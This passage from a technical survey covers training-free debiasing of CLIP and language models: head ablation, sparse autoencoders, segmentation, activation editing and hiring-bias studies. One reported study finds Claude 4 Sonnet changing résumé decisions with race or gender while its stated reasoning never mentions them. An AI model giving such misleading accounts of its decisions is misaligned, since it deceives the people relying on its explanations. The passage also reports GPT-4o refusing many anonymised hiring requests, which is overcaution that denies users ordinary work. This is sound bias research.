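Choosing $\lambda$ raises a similar problem, because a user without group labels for some validation images would have to guess its value. On Waterbirds, $\lambda$ is 10 for DAT and 1 for DAT*, and on CelebA it is 1 for both.

### When the rare group has few or no examples

The Waterbirds training set contains only 56 images of waterbirds on land, and all of them serve as reference images. If a group has fewer images than the chosen number, DAT sets the group's sparsity to infinity, which reduces its corrected score to zero, even though that group most needs help.

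In another invented example, a waterbird on land has a similarity of 0.25 to every prompt, $\lambda=1$, and its own group has no reference set. Its sparsity is 1.2 among landbirds on land, which share its background, and 1.5 among waterbirds on water. The corrected scores are 0.208 for landbirds on land, 0.167 for waterbirds on water and zero for its own group. The average for the waterbird class is (0 + 0.167 + 0.25)/3 ≈ 0.139, so DAT predicts "landbird". With a full reference set and a sparsity of 1.0, its own group would have had the highest corrected score, 0.25.

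A user can choose smaller reference sets, but $k$ limits how small they can be. With $k=10$, the setting for Waterbirds, each reference image needs ten others in its set, so a set needs at least eleven images. The rarest groups in UrbanCars have only ten training images each. A lower $k$ would allow smaller sets, but the estimate would then depend on very few images.

DAT could not build a reference set for malignant lesions with a colour patch on ISIC, because the dataset has no such images. TIE* would still work, since it only needs images with a patch, whatever the lesion. But all the ISIC images with a patch show benign lesions, so if the patch direction contains some features of benign lesions, the average shift will be too large. In Lu and colleagues' model, that would cause false alarms for benign lesions with a patch, which are less dangerous than missed cancers.

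## Editing the network's internal parts or the image at test time

Projection and reference images both work on CLIP's finished embedding, which already combines information about the bird and its background. A user who can run the model can intervene earlier, either by switching off parts of the image encoder or by changing the picture before encoding it. A user can also split the finished embedding into thousands of smaller parts and edit only some of them.

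### Attention heads that carry the background

In each layer of a vision transformer, the attention heads add what they collect from the image patches to a running total. If one ignores a scaling step, the final embedding is a sum

$$\phi_I(x)=\sum_{l,h}c_{l,h}(x)+\text{other terms},$$

where $c_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$. The score of a prompt splits in the same way, so one can measure how much each head adds to "waterbird".

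Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, found that nearly all of the direct contribution to CLIP's image representation comes from the last four attention layers, which have 64 heads in total in ViT-L/14. To learn what each head does, they had ChatGPT write 3,498 short image descriptions. For each head, their algorithm picks the description along which the head's output varies most, projects out that direction and repeats. Some heads were specialised. One head's top descriptions were about counting, such as "Image with six subjects", and another's were about places, such as "Photo captured in the Arizona desert".

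They then marked the location heads by hand and replaced each head's output with its average over many images. Each of these heads now adds the same vector to every embedding, so it no longer separates water from land.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 47.7% to 72.9% with ViT-L/14, from 45.6% to 57.5% with ViT-B/16, and from 37.2% to 43.3% with ViT-H/14. Part of this gain may not depend on which heads are removed, since removing ten random heads from ViT-L/14 gave 57.7% in the best of five trials. The method counts only direct contributions, so earlier heads can still pass background information to later ones. Several heads may also perform the same function, which is one explanation for the chest X-ray results in the third section.

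Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, replace the manual reading with a comparison of right and wrong answers. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct (LTC), has four steps:

1. Take sample images whose background is misleading, and record which head contributed most to each prediction.
2. Compare the images that CLIP got wrong with those it got right. Heads that dominate more often in the errors count as spurious, and heads that dominate more often in the correct answers count as bird heads.
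3. Replace the output of the spurious heads with its average.
4. Ask GPT-4o for visual differences between the classes, and double the components along those directions in the bird heads only. RoboShot does the same to the whole embedding.

The table gives the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in per cent, that Yeo and colleagues report.

| Correction | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
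| None | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Location heads marked by hand | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| RoboShot | 57.5 | 70.5 | 60.7 |
| Calibrated projection | 68.1 | 73.3 | 18.1 |
| LTC, step 3 only | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| LTC, step 4 only | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| LTC | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| LTC with backgrounds inferred by CLIP | 61.8 | 75.5 | 73.7 |

LTC's main advantage is that it works about equally well on all three models. On ViT-L/14 it beats calibrated projection by only 1.3 points, so the abstract's claim of a gain of over 50% compared with other training-free methods is misleading. Most of LTC's gain comes from amplifying the bird heads. Amplifying the same kind of directions in the whole embedding gave only 42.8% to 45.6%, so the location of the amplification matters a great deal.

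The method needs class and background labels for the sample. Yeo and colleagues list 4,795 images, the size of the Waterbirds training set, of which 240 have a misleading background. When they located the heads with all the images instead of those 240, worst-group accuracy with ViT-B/16 dropped to 15%, because LTC wrongly identified background heads as bird heads and amplified them. On CounterAnimal's wildlife photographs, the heads found on Waterbirds raised accuracy on the harder backgrounds by only 0.2 to 1.1 points.

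In CLIP ViT-B/16, the spurious head seemed to link backgrounds with birds. Removing it harmed background recognition much less than removing the heads that encode the background itself. For gender and occupation, the heads that link and the heads that encode were the same, so the two can't always be separated.

Both methods leave the weights unchanged but require a copy of the model, because a company's API normally returns only the final embedding. Once the heads are chosen, classification takes about as long as before.

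### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list. In a common form,

$$z=\max(0,\,We+b),\qquad \hat e=Dz+c .$$

Training makes $\hat e$ close to the embedding $e$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is called a unit, and the corresponding column of $D$ is the direction that the unit adds. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) explains that people interpret a direction by looking at what the inputs that activate it have in common. Ideally, "waterbird" would activate one unit for birds and another for water, and a user could switch off the water unit without affecting the bird unit.

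In *SEM*, Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) apply this to CLIP's text embeddings, where they consider bias and useful information too entangled to edit directly. SEM suppresses units that respond to both neutral captions and the class prompt, and keeps those specific to the class.

Used alone, this rule can keep a water unit, because the unit looks specific to waterbirds if "waterbird" activates it and most neutral captions do not. Someone would then have to name the bias. The method has three variants, and a later section compares its results on UrbanCars with those of other methods.

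SEM needs a separate 16,384-unit autoencoder for each CLIP model. For the 768-dimensional embeddings of ViT-L/14, a plain autoencoder of that size has about 25 million weights, which is small compared with CLIP. The correction runs once per prompt and requires no training of CLIP, so a user with the autoencoder could apply it to text embeddings received through an interface, without access to CLIP's weights.

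Units are not always as separate as the method requires. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues argue against editing single coordinates of an ordinary embedding because one coordinate mixes several features, the relevant coordinates change between datasets, and some of the bias remains. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate the mixed features, but it could still have the other two problems.

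In *debiaSAE*, Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a reason to be cautious about labels on units. They edited PaliGemma 2, a model that answers questions about images, using units whose descriptions mentioned fairness or gender equity. On a test of matching pronouns to people in photographs, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 69.2% when they pushed one unit strongly down. On a version with misleading questions, it rose from 52.4% to 67.8% when they pushed the same unit strongly up. The second edit also turned a large advantage for men into a smaller one for women. These results are hard to explain if the unit simply stood for fairness. They also tried several units, editing methods and strengths, so the best results may partly reflect selection.

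In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) also use sparse autoencoders to locate units for social attributes. They train the autoencoders on face images or captions without labels for those attributes.

### SegDebias: neutralising everything except the object

If the background misleads CLIP, the most direct remedy is to change the background. *SegDebias* does this separately for each image:

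1. Name the part of the image that defines the class, such as the bird or the hair.
2. Find that part with an object detector and trace its outline with a segmentation model.
3. Cut it out, and adjust the pixels of the rest until CLIP finds the rest equally similar to every class prompt.
4. Put the object back and classify the whole image.

With $x_{\text{rest}}$ for the image without the object and $\delta$ for a change to its pixels, step 3 minimises

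$$\sum_{i<j}\Big[\cos\big(\phi_I(x_{\text{rest}}+\delta),\phi_T(t_i)\big)-\cos\big(\phi_I(x_{\text{rest}}+\delta),\phi_T(t_j)\big)\Big]^2$$

and stops when the largest difference between two classes is below 0.001.

With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.3% to 71.6% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.6% on CelebA. Average accuracy rose by 3.8 points on Waterbirds and fell by 2.5 on CelebA. Smaller models improved less in worst-group accuracy and lost more average accuracy. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.8% to 36.4% with ViT-B/16 and from 41.5% to 50.2% with ViT-B/32, while average accuracy fell by 5 and 8 points, respectively.

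Deleting the background is less effective. With ViT-L/14, showing only the bird gave a worst-group accuracy of 56.5%, and pasting it onto a random noisy background gave 64.3%. The adjustment in step 3 adds about 7 points to the random-noise result. But even a perfectly balanced background may bias the prediction once the bird is put back, because CLIP's embedding of the whole image is not the sum of the embeddings of its parts. The hole left by the bird also has the bird's outline, so step 3 may cancel some genuine evidence about its shape.

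SegDebias needs no labels, sample images or description of the bias. The pixel adjustment took less than 70 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU, excluding the time taken by the detector and the segmentation model. The adjustment requires gradients through CLIP's image encoder, so the user needs the weights even though they never change.

Isolating the object with a segmentation model assumes that the misleading feature lies outside the object. This is true of the Waterbirds backgrounds and of a hospital label in the corner of an X-ray, but not of a watermark printed across a carton or the word "dog" on a cat's jumper, which the model would keep along with the object. The assumption partly fails for CelebA, because isolating the hair removes the face but keeps the hair's length and style, which also correlate with gender. Some classes, such as weddings and funerals, have no region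 to isolate because the setting is part of what distinguishes them.

### Gradient probes: finding the bias through the model's mistakes

SegDebias avoids naming the bias by naming the object. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, published in May, name neither. Their method looks for internal features that would have to change for the model to correct its mistakes. It needs a set of held-out images with class labels, but no labels for the background:

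1. For each class, cut patches from the images that the model assigns to it. Factor the activations of a late layer into about ten "concepts", which are directions that can only be added, never subtracted.
2. For each misclassified image, change the activations $a$ by one gradient step that reduces the loss, $a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L$. The weights stay the same.
3. Score each concept. Let $E_{\text{FN}}$ be how often the step switches it on in images of the class that the model missed, minus how often it switches it off. Let $E_{\text{FP}}$ be how often the step switches it off in images that the model wrongly assigned to the class, minus how often it switches it on. The score is $\tfrac12(E_{\text{FN}}+E_{\text{FP}})$.
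4. At test time, subtract every concept that scores above 0.55 and rescale the activations to their old length.

The reasoning is that a waterbird that the model misclassifies still has the features of a waterbird, so it probably lacks a water background. Similarly, a landbird that the model calls a waterbird probably has water behind it. On Waterbirds, the suspicious concepts did look like backgrounds, with typical patches showing bamboo for landbirds and waves for waterbirds.

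With a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds, suppression raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% and average accuracy from 82.1% to 86.4%. Suppressing the same number of random concepts gave a worst-group accuracy of 43.7%. The retrained models that Vitry and colleagues cite reached between 86.7% and 92.9%, but these were larger ResNet-50s. The comparison on CelebA is fairer because all the models are ResNet-50s. Suppression raised worst-group accuracy there from 43.4% to 53.8%, while the retrained models reached between 81.1% and 88.9%, so most of the gap is not due to model size.

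On coloured handwritten digits, where colour is the misleading cue, suppression lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 23.0%. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and shape share directions in that model, so removing one damages the other. The method also needs enough mistakes to learn from. They justified the cut-off of 0.55 partly with masks that separate birds from backgrounds, so a user without such masks has to assume that the same value will work on their data.

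These tests used trained classifiers, not zero-shot CLIP. The factorisation requires non-negative activations, but CLIP's embeddings contain negative values, so the method would need changes before it could be used with CLIP. The method also requires access to the activations and the final layer.

### Deciding which inputs to correct

All of these methods correct every input, including those where the bias does no harm. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, published in July, first test whether an input needs correcting. Their main case is image search, where a query such as "a photo of a doctor" may return mostly men. For a query $q$ with best match $y^*$ and a set $A$ of prompts that name demographic groups, the method corrects the search only if

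$$\cos(q,y^*)-\frac1{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(a,y^*)<0.02 .$$

The correction runs when the best match's similarity to the query is close to its average similarity to the group prompts. For example, it runs if these values are 0.25 and 0.24, but not if they are 0.25 and 0.15. The correction updates the encoder's weights in ten gradient steps that reward a balanced set of results, then resets them before the next query. Other queries get three steps aimed only at improving the match.

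Correcting every query reduced age imbalance about as much as correcting only selected ones, but ImageNet accuracy was 54.0% instead of 70.4%. With either method, the most over-represented age group appeared about 1.16 times as often as it would under equal shares, compared with 1.83 times when the updates only improved the match.

The test for when to correct did very well, triggering the correction on at least 99.8% of queries from two datasets of people and on 0.1% of those from ImageNet, though it failed on some photographs of people in which objects or scenery dominated. But telling pictures of people from ImageNet pictures is an easy version of the problem. Every Waterbirds picture has a background, so a useful test would have to recognise the pictures in which the background misleads. Han and colleagues measured demographic balance, not worst-group accuracy, so their results do not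 show whether this is possible.

The method is much slower than plain CLIP, which took 4.5 milliseconds per query. The method took 111 milliseconds without the correction and 467 with it. Han and colleagues call it training-free, but it runs gradient descent on the encoder for every query, so it needs access to the weights and is closer to a very brief fine-tuning. It also uses labelled face images to define the groups and a larger CLIP model to assess the matches. When the assessing model was the same size as the model being corrected, the gain in balance remained, but most of the gain in ImageNet accuracy disappeared.

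## Language models: instructions, activation editing and fine-tuning

Unlike CLIP, chat models can follow instructions, such as a request to ignore an applicant's gender. Language models can also do many tasks from a prompt alone, so the choice between fine-tuning a model and using it as is arises for text too. RoboShot's text results came from classifying embeddings, whereas most of the studies below test a model's answers.

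### Shortcuts before and after fine-tuning

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, the standard training set, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it, so a model can learn to predict implication whenever the words overlap.

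The HANS test set exposes this shortcut with pairs such as "The managers near the scientist resigned" and "The scientist resigned". Every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the first does not imply the second. The implication does hold in half of the HANS pairs, so a model that always predicts implication scores 50%.

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, tested RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, before and after fine-tuning. To test it without training, they put a gap between the two sentences in each example and compared the probabilities that the model gave to "yes", "maybe" and "no" there. They then fine-tuned the model on 16 to 512 examples per class.

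Training on 512 examples per class raised accuracy on MNLI from 51.1% to 84.3% but lowered it on HANS from 62.6% to 54.8%. On the HANS pairs that share words but not a whole phrase, accuracy dropped below 10% when the first sentence did not imply the second and reached 100% when it did. The same thing happened on two other tasks. For example, training the model to spot duplicate questions lowered its score on PAWS, a set of question pairs with heavily overlapping words, from 51.8 to 29.6.

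Fine-tuning taught the model the shortcut, but the original model was not a strong alternative. It classified only about half of the MNLI examples correctly and scored 12.6 points above chance on HANS.

Utama and colleagues reduced the damage with a penalty on moving the weights $\theta_i$ away from their pretrained values $\theta_i^0$:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{task}}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2 .$$

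LDIFS, described in the third section, similarly keeps a model's features from changing. The penalty recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost on HANS and a third of that lost on PAWS, but lowered accuracy on MNLI by 1.6 points.

*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuned models with a version of GPT-3 given only 16 labelled examples in its prompt. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) tested GPT-4o without any examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The RoBERTa results with at most 512 examples per class come from Utama and colleagues, the BERT-base and GPT-4o results from Min and colleagues, and the others from Si and colleagues.

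| Model | Training or examples | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | none | 51.1 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | fine-tuned, 512 examples per class | 84.3 | 54.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | the same, with the penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | fine-tuned on the MNLI training set | 89.1 | 77.1 |
| BERT-large | fine-tuned on the MNLI training set | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| BERT-base | fine-tuned on the MNLI training set | 84 | 52 |
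| GPT-3 | 16 examples in the prompt | 77.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o | none | 91 | 82 |

Si and colleagues conclude that prompting is more robust because GPT-3 lost only 2.3 points between MNLI and HANS, while RoBERTa lost 12.0. But RoBERTa was still more accurate on HANS, and GPT-3's small gap is due in large part to its lower score on MNLI. PAWS provides better evidence for their conclusion, since GPT-3 scored 73.7% there, compared with about 40% for both fine-tuned models.

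RoBERTa's results also suggest that the harm from fine-tuning depends on the amount of training data. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples per class made the model worse on HANS, while fine-tuning on the full training set made it much better. This reading is tentative because the two experiments differ in other ways. GPT-4o did best on both tests, but its lead can't be credited to prompting alone, because it is far larger than the fine-tuned models and there is no fine-tuned GPT-4o to compare it with.

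BERT-base relied on the shortcut almost completely, answering "yes" to 94.7% of the HANS pairs. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary fine-tuning was 1% to 10% accurate on the three kinds of HANS pairs where the shortcut fails. A product-of-experts method, which trains the model alongside a deliberately biased one, raised overall HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. LEACE reached only 57.3%, because it lowered accuracy to 72% on the pairs where the implication holds. All the other methods stayed above 97% on those pairs.

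### Shortcuts in newer models

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, published a test of eight prompted language models in November. They deleted words from the sentences and measured how much of a model's accuracy above chance survived:

$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{damaged}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c},$$

where $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is chance. Without nouns, people often can't tell how two sentences relate. Yet a fine-tuned RoBERTa model kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI, and the seven prompted models that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 70%. On ANLI, whose authors wrote the sentences to fool models and so left fewer cues, RoBERTa kept 24% and the prompted models 14% to 29%. Fine-tuned and prompted models thus share much the same weakness.

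To rule out that the models had memorized MNLI from their training data, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected new sentence pairs, 168 in the style of MNLI and 148 without its best-known cues, such as "not" in contradictions. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes words like "not" and "never", and the seven models tested this way kept less of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs. This is good evidence that prompted models use such words as clues.

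The models do not depend much on the cues when the sentences are intact. On complete pairs without cues, the eight models scored 93% to 98%, compared with 98% to 100% on the MNLI-style pairs. However, the new pairs were easy, and in most cases a single volunteer checked the label. Deleting nouns also tests something different from HANS. Guessing from the word "not" is sensible when half the sentence is missing. HANS keeps the full meaning and sets the cue against it, which is the situation that matters for a biased decision.

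### Instructions that work only in simple tests

An instruction can greatly change a language model's answers, but not always as intended. Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 eight example questions whose answers all followed a social stereotype. When the text of a new question did not contain the answer, GPT-3 chose "unknown" only 2.6% of the time. Adding an instruction to treat groups equally, and to choose "unknown" when information was missing, raised this to 96.6%. But when the text did contain the answer, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 51.5%, because GPT-3 now chose "unknown" much more often on those questions too.

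In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether anti-bias instructions work in hiring. They asked models to decide whether a candidate should get an interview, and changed only the name on the résumé or other signals of race and gender. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

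In the simple version of the test, the instructions worked. The gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was about two percentage points or less in all four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include:

- the company's name and location
- a description of its culture from its public careers page
- in some tests, a rule to accept only candidates in the top 10%

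With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap averaged over the four instructions was 12 points, and single instructions produced gaps of up to 15 points. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

Small changes to the prompt made the bias appear and disappear. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before deciding, but returned when Karvonen and Marks added the top-10% rule. They suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted those phrases.

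Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the written reasoning. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned that signal. A recruiter who read the reasoning for only one version of a résumé would have seen an ordinary explanation.

### Setting race and gender to a neutral value

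Karvonen and Marks therefore changed the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Their method takes two directions, one for race and one for gender, from short synthetic texts that state or imply a person's group. For each attribute and each layer:

1. Average the activations for each of the two groups, which gives $r_+$ and $r_-$.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its standard deviation and scale the result to length one. This is the direction $u$.
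3. Compute the midpoint between the groups along that direction, $b=\tfrac12\big(\langle r_+,u\rangle+\langle r_-,u\rangle\big)$.
4. During use, move every activation $v$ to the midpoint:

$$v'=v-\sum_{d\,\in\,\{\text{race},\,\text{gender}\}}\big(\langle v,u_d\rangle-b_d\big)\,u_d .$$

This is an affine edit, meaning a projection followed by a fixed shift. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one that varies with gender and one that varies with work experience. Texts about women average (5, 2) and texts about men average (1, 2), so $u=(1,0)$ and $b=3$. If two candidates have activations (4.5, 7) and (0.5, 7), the edit changes both to (3, 7). The next layer then receives the same input for both candidates, with the experience number unchanged.

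Plain projection would set the first number to 0, outside the model's usual range of 1 to 5. In early tests, setting the component to zero worked in two models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The groups' averages can still differ after the edit. Because step 2 divides by the standard deviations, $u$ may point in a different direction from the difference between the averages. For example, if the averages differ by (4, 1) and the standard deviations are 4 and 1, then $u$ is about (0.71, 0.71), and a difference of (1.5, −1.5) remains after the edit. The method therefore lacks LEACE's guarantee, and only tests can show how well it works.

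In those tests, the gap remaining after the edit was usually below one point and always below 2.5 in all four open models, including with the prompts where instructions had failed. The edit also helped when the résumé gave no name but mentioned membership of an alumni network. Karvonen and Marks compared the historically Black institutions Howard and Morehouse with Georgetown and Emory. In this test and another that combined General Motors' details with the top-10% rule, gaps reached 7.6 points before the edit and were typically below 2.5 afterwards. The directions came from texts about other situations, so they evidently capture more than particular names.

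The effect on general ability varied. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in per cent.

| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | −0.1 |

In settings without bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8%. MMLU scores give little information about performance on tasks where a person's sex matters, such as medical advice, so a user would want to switch the edit off for those. The method updates no weights, but someone has to name the attributes and provide texts for both groups. The study covered only Black and White men and women, and its prompts generally lacked a full job description.

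### Conflicting results from other hiring studies

Other experiments support the finding that instructions are unreliable. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. The résumés scored 0.16 points higher under female names on a scale from 1 to 10. An instruction to disregard name and gender reduced the difference by an estimated 0.02 points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction.

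*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar instruction also failed with GPT-3.5. The study used real applications for teaching jobs, including interview transcripts, which may explain why the instruction did not work as it had in simpler tests.

Asking a model to explain itself is no more dependable. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Asking for reasons did not consistently reduce bias, and neither did a statement about diversity. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

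In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models with and without a request for a short explanation in the prompt. When the models compared two résumés, the average gap in win rates between the best- and worst-placed groups was 6.5 points without explanations and 7.2 with them. The gap shrank in some models and grew in others, so the average change is weak evidence of harm, but explanations clearly didn't solve the problem.

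In the Japanese study, removing names eliminated nearly all of the advantage for women, but the design guaranteed this result. The male and female versions differed only in the name, so without it the two prompts were identical and any remaining difference was noise. Real applications contain other clues to an applicant's group. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the teaching applications, the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed. Those differences may come from these clues or from real differences in qualifications, and this test can't separate the two.

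Tan and colleagues isolated the other clues by writing 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnic groups and a gender. Models could still identify ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages, and gender from the activities and hobbies. Chinese men ranked highest most often, while Indian and Malay candidates ranked lowest.

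When Tan and colleagues' models scored résumés one at a time, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, which conflicts with the studies in which women did better. In direct comparisons, men ranked higher among Chinese and Caucasian candidates but lower among Indian and Malay ones. One likely reason for the conflict is that a hobby carries more information than a name. The men's résumés mentioned hobbies such as a robotics club or building computers, which a model might count as a skill. That can't explain everything, because the Chinese version also won most often in a test where only the stated language differed and no job required it.

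The direction of the bias depends on the question. In tests by Gerszberg and colleagues, models were more likely to hire women, but most recommended lower pay for women than for men. The pay gap averaged less than three cents per dollar across industries. A correction that favours men or women could therefore improve one decision and make another worse.

### SHIFT: a person chooses which features to switch off

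The affine edit works only for attributes that someone has named in advance. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, describe a method that instead shows a person what a classifier is using. SHIFT starts from a trained classifier and from sparse autoencoders fitted to the language model's activations. Each unit of an autoencoder counts as a feature. The method has four steps:

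1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's loss $m$. Switching off a feature with activation $a$ changes the loss by about $-a\,\partial m/\partial a$. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that averages the gradient over ten points between $a$ and zero.
2. Have a person inspect the features with the largest effects, by reading texts that activate each one and seeing which words it makes more likely.
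3. Set the features that are irrelevant to the task to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the original data.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on short professional biographies. Every professor in their training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. Methods such as group DRO can't help because there are no female professors or male nurses to upweight. Just Train Twice would also have few, if any, errors to upweight, since a classifier that relies on gender makes no mistakes on such data.

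The classifier was a linear layer on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Step 1 found 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. The table gives accuracy in per cent on a balanced test set. The gender column measures how often the classifier's answers match gender instead of profession, so 50 is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
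|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT, steps 1 to 3 | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With further training, SHIFT came within three points of a classifier trained on balanced data. Using human judgement to choose which features to switch off also helped. Worst-group accuracy was only 62.9% when Marks and colleagues instead switched off the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, a method that requires balanced labels.

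SHIFT is only partly training-free. Steps 1 to 3 do not update any weights, although step 1 needs gradients. But the method starts from a classifier trained on labelled examples, and it needs autoencoders, which take a lot of computation to train if suitable ones do not already exist. Step 4 is ordinary training, which could restore the bias because gender still predicts the answer in the data, but in this experiment the reliance on gender fell slightly further.

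SHIFT's main advantage is that it doesn't need data that separates the label from the spurious cue, though a user would still need some to measure whether the edit worked. The test was also favourable, because a person can read 67 features in an afternoon and gender is easy to recognise. A larger model might use many more features, some of them hard to label, and the autoencoders miss part of what the model computes.

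### What users of closed models can change

Both activation editing and SHIFT need access to the model's internal values. Hoffstedde and colleagues point out that people who use a closed model through a company's interface can't edit its representations or weights, so instructions are one of the few remedies left to them. The company could apply an activation edit itself, but its customers can change only what they send, for example by rewording the instruction or removing names.

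Changing the input can also have side effects. In the Japanese study, a filter replaced each name with a placeholder that marked a private person, and GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests. A user without special access can at least measure the bias by submitting the same application under different names and comparing the decisions. The test should use the full prompt with all the company's details, because Karvonen and Marks's results show that a shorter prompt may reveal no gap.

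## Unknown biases, several biases at once, and comparisons between methods

Most corrections require someone to suspect a bias first, much as an employer must suspect a gender bias before testing for it by submitting the same application under different names. In the training data, water appears with waterbirds, but nothing labels the water as background and the beak as part of the bird, so that information has to come from another source.

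### Why labelled examples are not enough

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that inputs and class labels alone cannot reveal which feature is spurious. Their example uses pictures of digits, each with a shape and a colour. Half of the pictures come from one source and half from another, and two situations are possible:

- The shape defines the class and matches the label in 75% of the pictures from both sources (the labels contain errors). The colour is spurious and matches the label in 80% of the pictures from one source and 90% from the other.
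- The colour defines the class and matches the label in 85% of the pictures from both sources. The shape is spurious and matches the label in 80% of the pictures from one source and 70% from the other.

In the mixture of the two sources, the shape matches the label in 75% of the pictures and the colour does in 85%, whichever situation is the real one. Each combination of shape, colour and label is also as common in one situation as in the other. A method given only the mixture has to treat both situations the same way, so it will fail in at least one.

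Lin and colleagues tested EIIL, a method that infers groups from a biased model, much as Just Train Twice does. In the test pictures, the spurious feature usually pointed to the wrong label. EIIL scored 67.2% when shape was the true feature and 17.8% when colour was. A method given the source of each picture scored 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively.

Knowing the source helps only if the misleading feature varies between sources. If it doesn't, the right feature can remain unidentifiable even with unlimited data, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* For example, if 95% of waterbirds were on water in every country, comparing countries would not reveal that the water is the spurious feature.

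Class names add some information, since a person who reads "waterbird" knows it means a bird. But CLIP's embedding of the word already contains part of the bias, so correcting the bias requires another source of information.

### What each method requires

That source can be a person, a language model, group labels, or an assumption about how biased models behave. The table covers the main image methods. The method in its last row, from *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026), relies on an assumption about the geometry of the embeddings.

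| Method | Source of information about the bias | Labels for the correction | What the user trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | group labels | class and group | whole network or part of it |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | group labels | class and group, for a balanced set | last layer |
| Just Train Twice | mistakes of a biased model | class | whole network or part of it |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | mistakes of a biased classifier | class | one linear layer |
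| Debiased prompt tuning | a person | class | prompt vectors |
| Calibrated projection | a person | none | nothing |
| TIE* | a person | none | nothing |
| RoboShot | a language model | none | nothing |
| PRISM | a language model | none | projection matrix |
| SEM, variant that names no bias | comparison with neutral captions | none | sparse autoencoder, once per CLIP model |
| SegDebias | a person, who names the object instead | none | nothing |
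| Density-Aware Translation | group labels | class and group, for reference images | nothing |
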